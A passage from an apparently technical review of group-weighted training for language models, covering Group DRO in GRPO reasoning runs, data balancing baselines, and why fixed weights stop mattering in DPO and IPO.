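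Fixed weights also don't have to be based on group size. In a convex game, the equilibrium weights are a fixed mixture, and training on them gives the worst-group solution if the weighted loss has a single minimum. Adaptive training can then find a good mixture, which a second run could hold constant. Ramesh and colleagues mention DoReMi, a similar existing pretraining method in which a small model learns weights for the topics and a larger model trains with them. The approach fails when the weighted loss has no unique minimum. For example, equal weights on the losses $-\theta$ and $\theta$ cancel them out, leaving the policy with no gradient. Fixed weights also can't help when the best weights change during training, as they might if the policy learns one group's preferences faster than another's.

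### Group DRO for reasoning

Changing weights make sense when groups are defined by current difficulty, because prompts become easier as the model learns. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 mathematics problems. It separately compared two methods with ordinary GRPO, one that adapts the weights on difficulty levels and one that leaves the weights unchanged but varies how many responses the model samples for each prompt. The table gives the share of test problems for which at least one of eight responses was correct.

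| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | Adaptive weights | Adaptive number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Adaptive weights gained 5 to 7 points. The effect on average accuracy varied much more between benchmarks. For the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.2% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only from 14.56% to 14.61% on the Minerva problems. Each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. Still, gains at all three sizes are unlikely to be chance alone.

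The last column shows that sampling more responses for uncertain prompts did about as well as reweighting them, so the improvement may not be specific to reweighting. The noise in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the number of responses, so for a fixed total, that number should be proportional to the square root of the prompt's variance. If half the prompts have nine times the variance of the other half and the average is four responses each, the best split is six and two, which cuts the total noise by 20%. Both methods direct effort to prompts where there is more to learn, and neither result requires protecting a worst group.

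The weights in these runs were also less restrained than the formulas suggest. Mixing in an equal share would give each group a minimum weight, but the policy update uses the exponentiated scores from before the mixing. In practice, the cap on the multipliers, the clipping of the scores and the moving average restrain the weights.

Ordinary GRPO gives every prompt the same weight, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of adapting the weights from that of making them unequal. A fixed rule that always doubled the weight of prompts in the middle levels would be a stronger baseline, since prompts would still pass through those levels as the model improved. Much of the advantage disappeared when other studies used stronger baselines, as in the equal-weight runs with Multi-Task GRPO's sampler and with AutoMixAlign's clipped loss.

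### Simple balancing, and weights that stop mattering

Researchers had the same argument earlier about classifiers. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) compared group DRO with giving classes or groups equal shares of the training data, either by reweighting or by discarding examples from the larger ones. On four standard datasets, balancing was competitive with the more elaborate methods. Group labels also mattered more for choosing which model to keep than for training it, which fits the doubts about the survey runs' learning-rate schedule.

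A second line of work questioned whether weights have any lasting effect in large networks. *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that weights influenced networks early in training but had less effect as training continued. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a broad class of overparameterised models, reweighting leads to the same kind of solution as ordinary training. This result covers adaptive schemes such as group DRO, and it still holds with a small amount of regularisation.

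Suppose DPO trains a model on two groups with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model has enough capacity to fit them independently. Under continuous gradient descent, the margin $m$ of a group with weight $w$ grows as $\dot m = w\,\sigma(-m)$, which gives $m + e^m = 1 + wt$ at time $t$.

| Time | Margin, weight 0.8 | Margin, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 8.99 | 7.60 |

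Early on, the first group's margin is nearly four times the second's. Later the difference between the two margins approaches $\log 4 = 1.39$ and stays there while both keep growing, so the weights no longer affect which response the policy prefers.

With IPO the effect disappears completely. Ramesh and colleagues give the exact solution for a linear policy. If row $i$ of the matrix $S$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights, then

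$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}.$$

When there are as many parameters as pairs and $S$ is invertible, the weights $W$ cancel and $\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta} S^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. The policy then hits the target margin on every pair, however the pairs are weighted. The synthetic experiments had four parameters and 300 pairs, which is one reason the weights could matter so much there. A language model has far more parameters than there are training pairs.

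How much of this applies to preference training depends on whether the model can satisfy every group at once. When two groups give opposite answers to the same prompt and nothing in the prompt identifies the group, even a very large model cannot satisfy both. In the opposed-groups example, the policy settles at $p = w$, so changing the weight changes the policy however long training lasts. When the prompt names the group, or when almost every prompt appears only once, a large enough model can fit all the pairs, and the classifier results become relevant.

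Short training then keeps the weights effective. Many preference-training runs make only one to three passes through the data, and a group with more weight makes more progress in that time. The survey runs were longer. Their learning rate dropped only after 4,000 iterations without improvement, which is about two passes through the roughly 2,000 training pairs even at one pair per step.

Ramesh and colleagues explain that if each comparison has a single recorded winner, no value of the penalty $\beta$ stops the DPO loss from pushing the reward difference toward infinity. Weights in DPO therefore keep their effect because training stops early, the learning rate is low or the labels truly conflict. Only with conflicting labels would they still determine the outcome after training to convergence.
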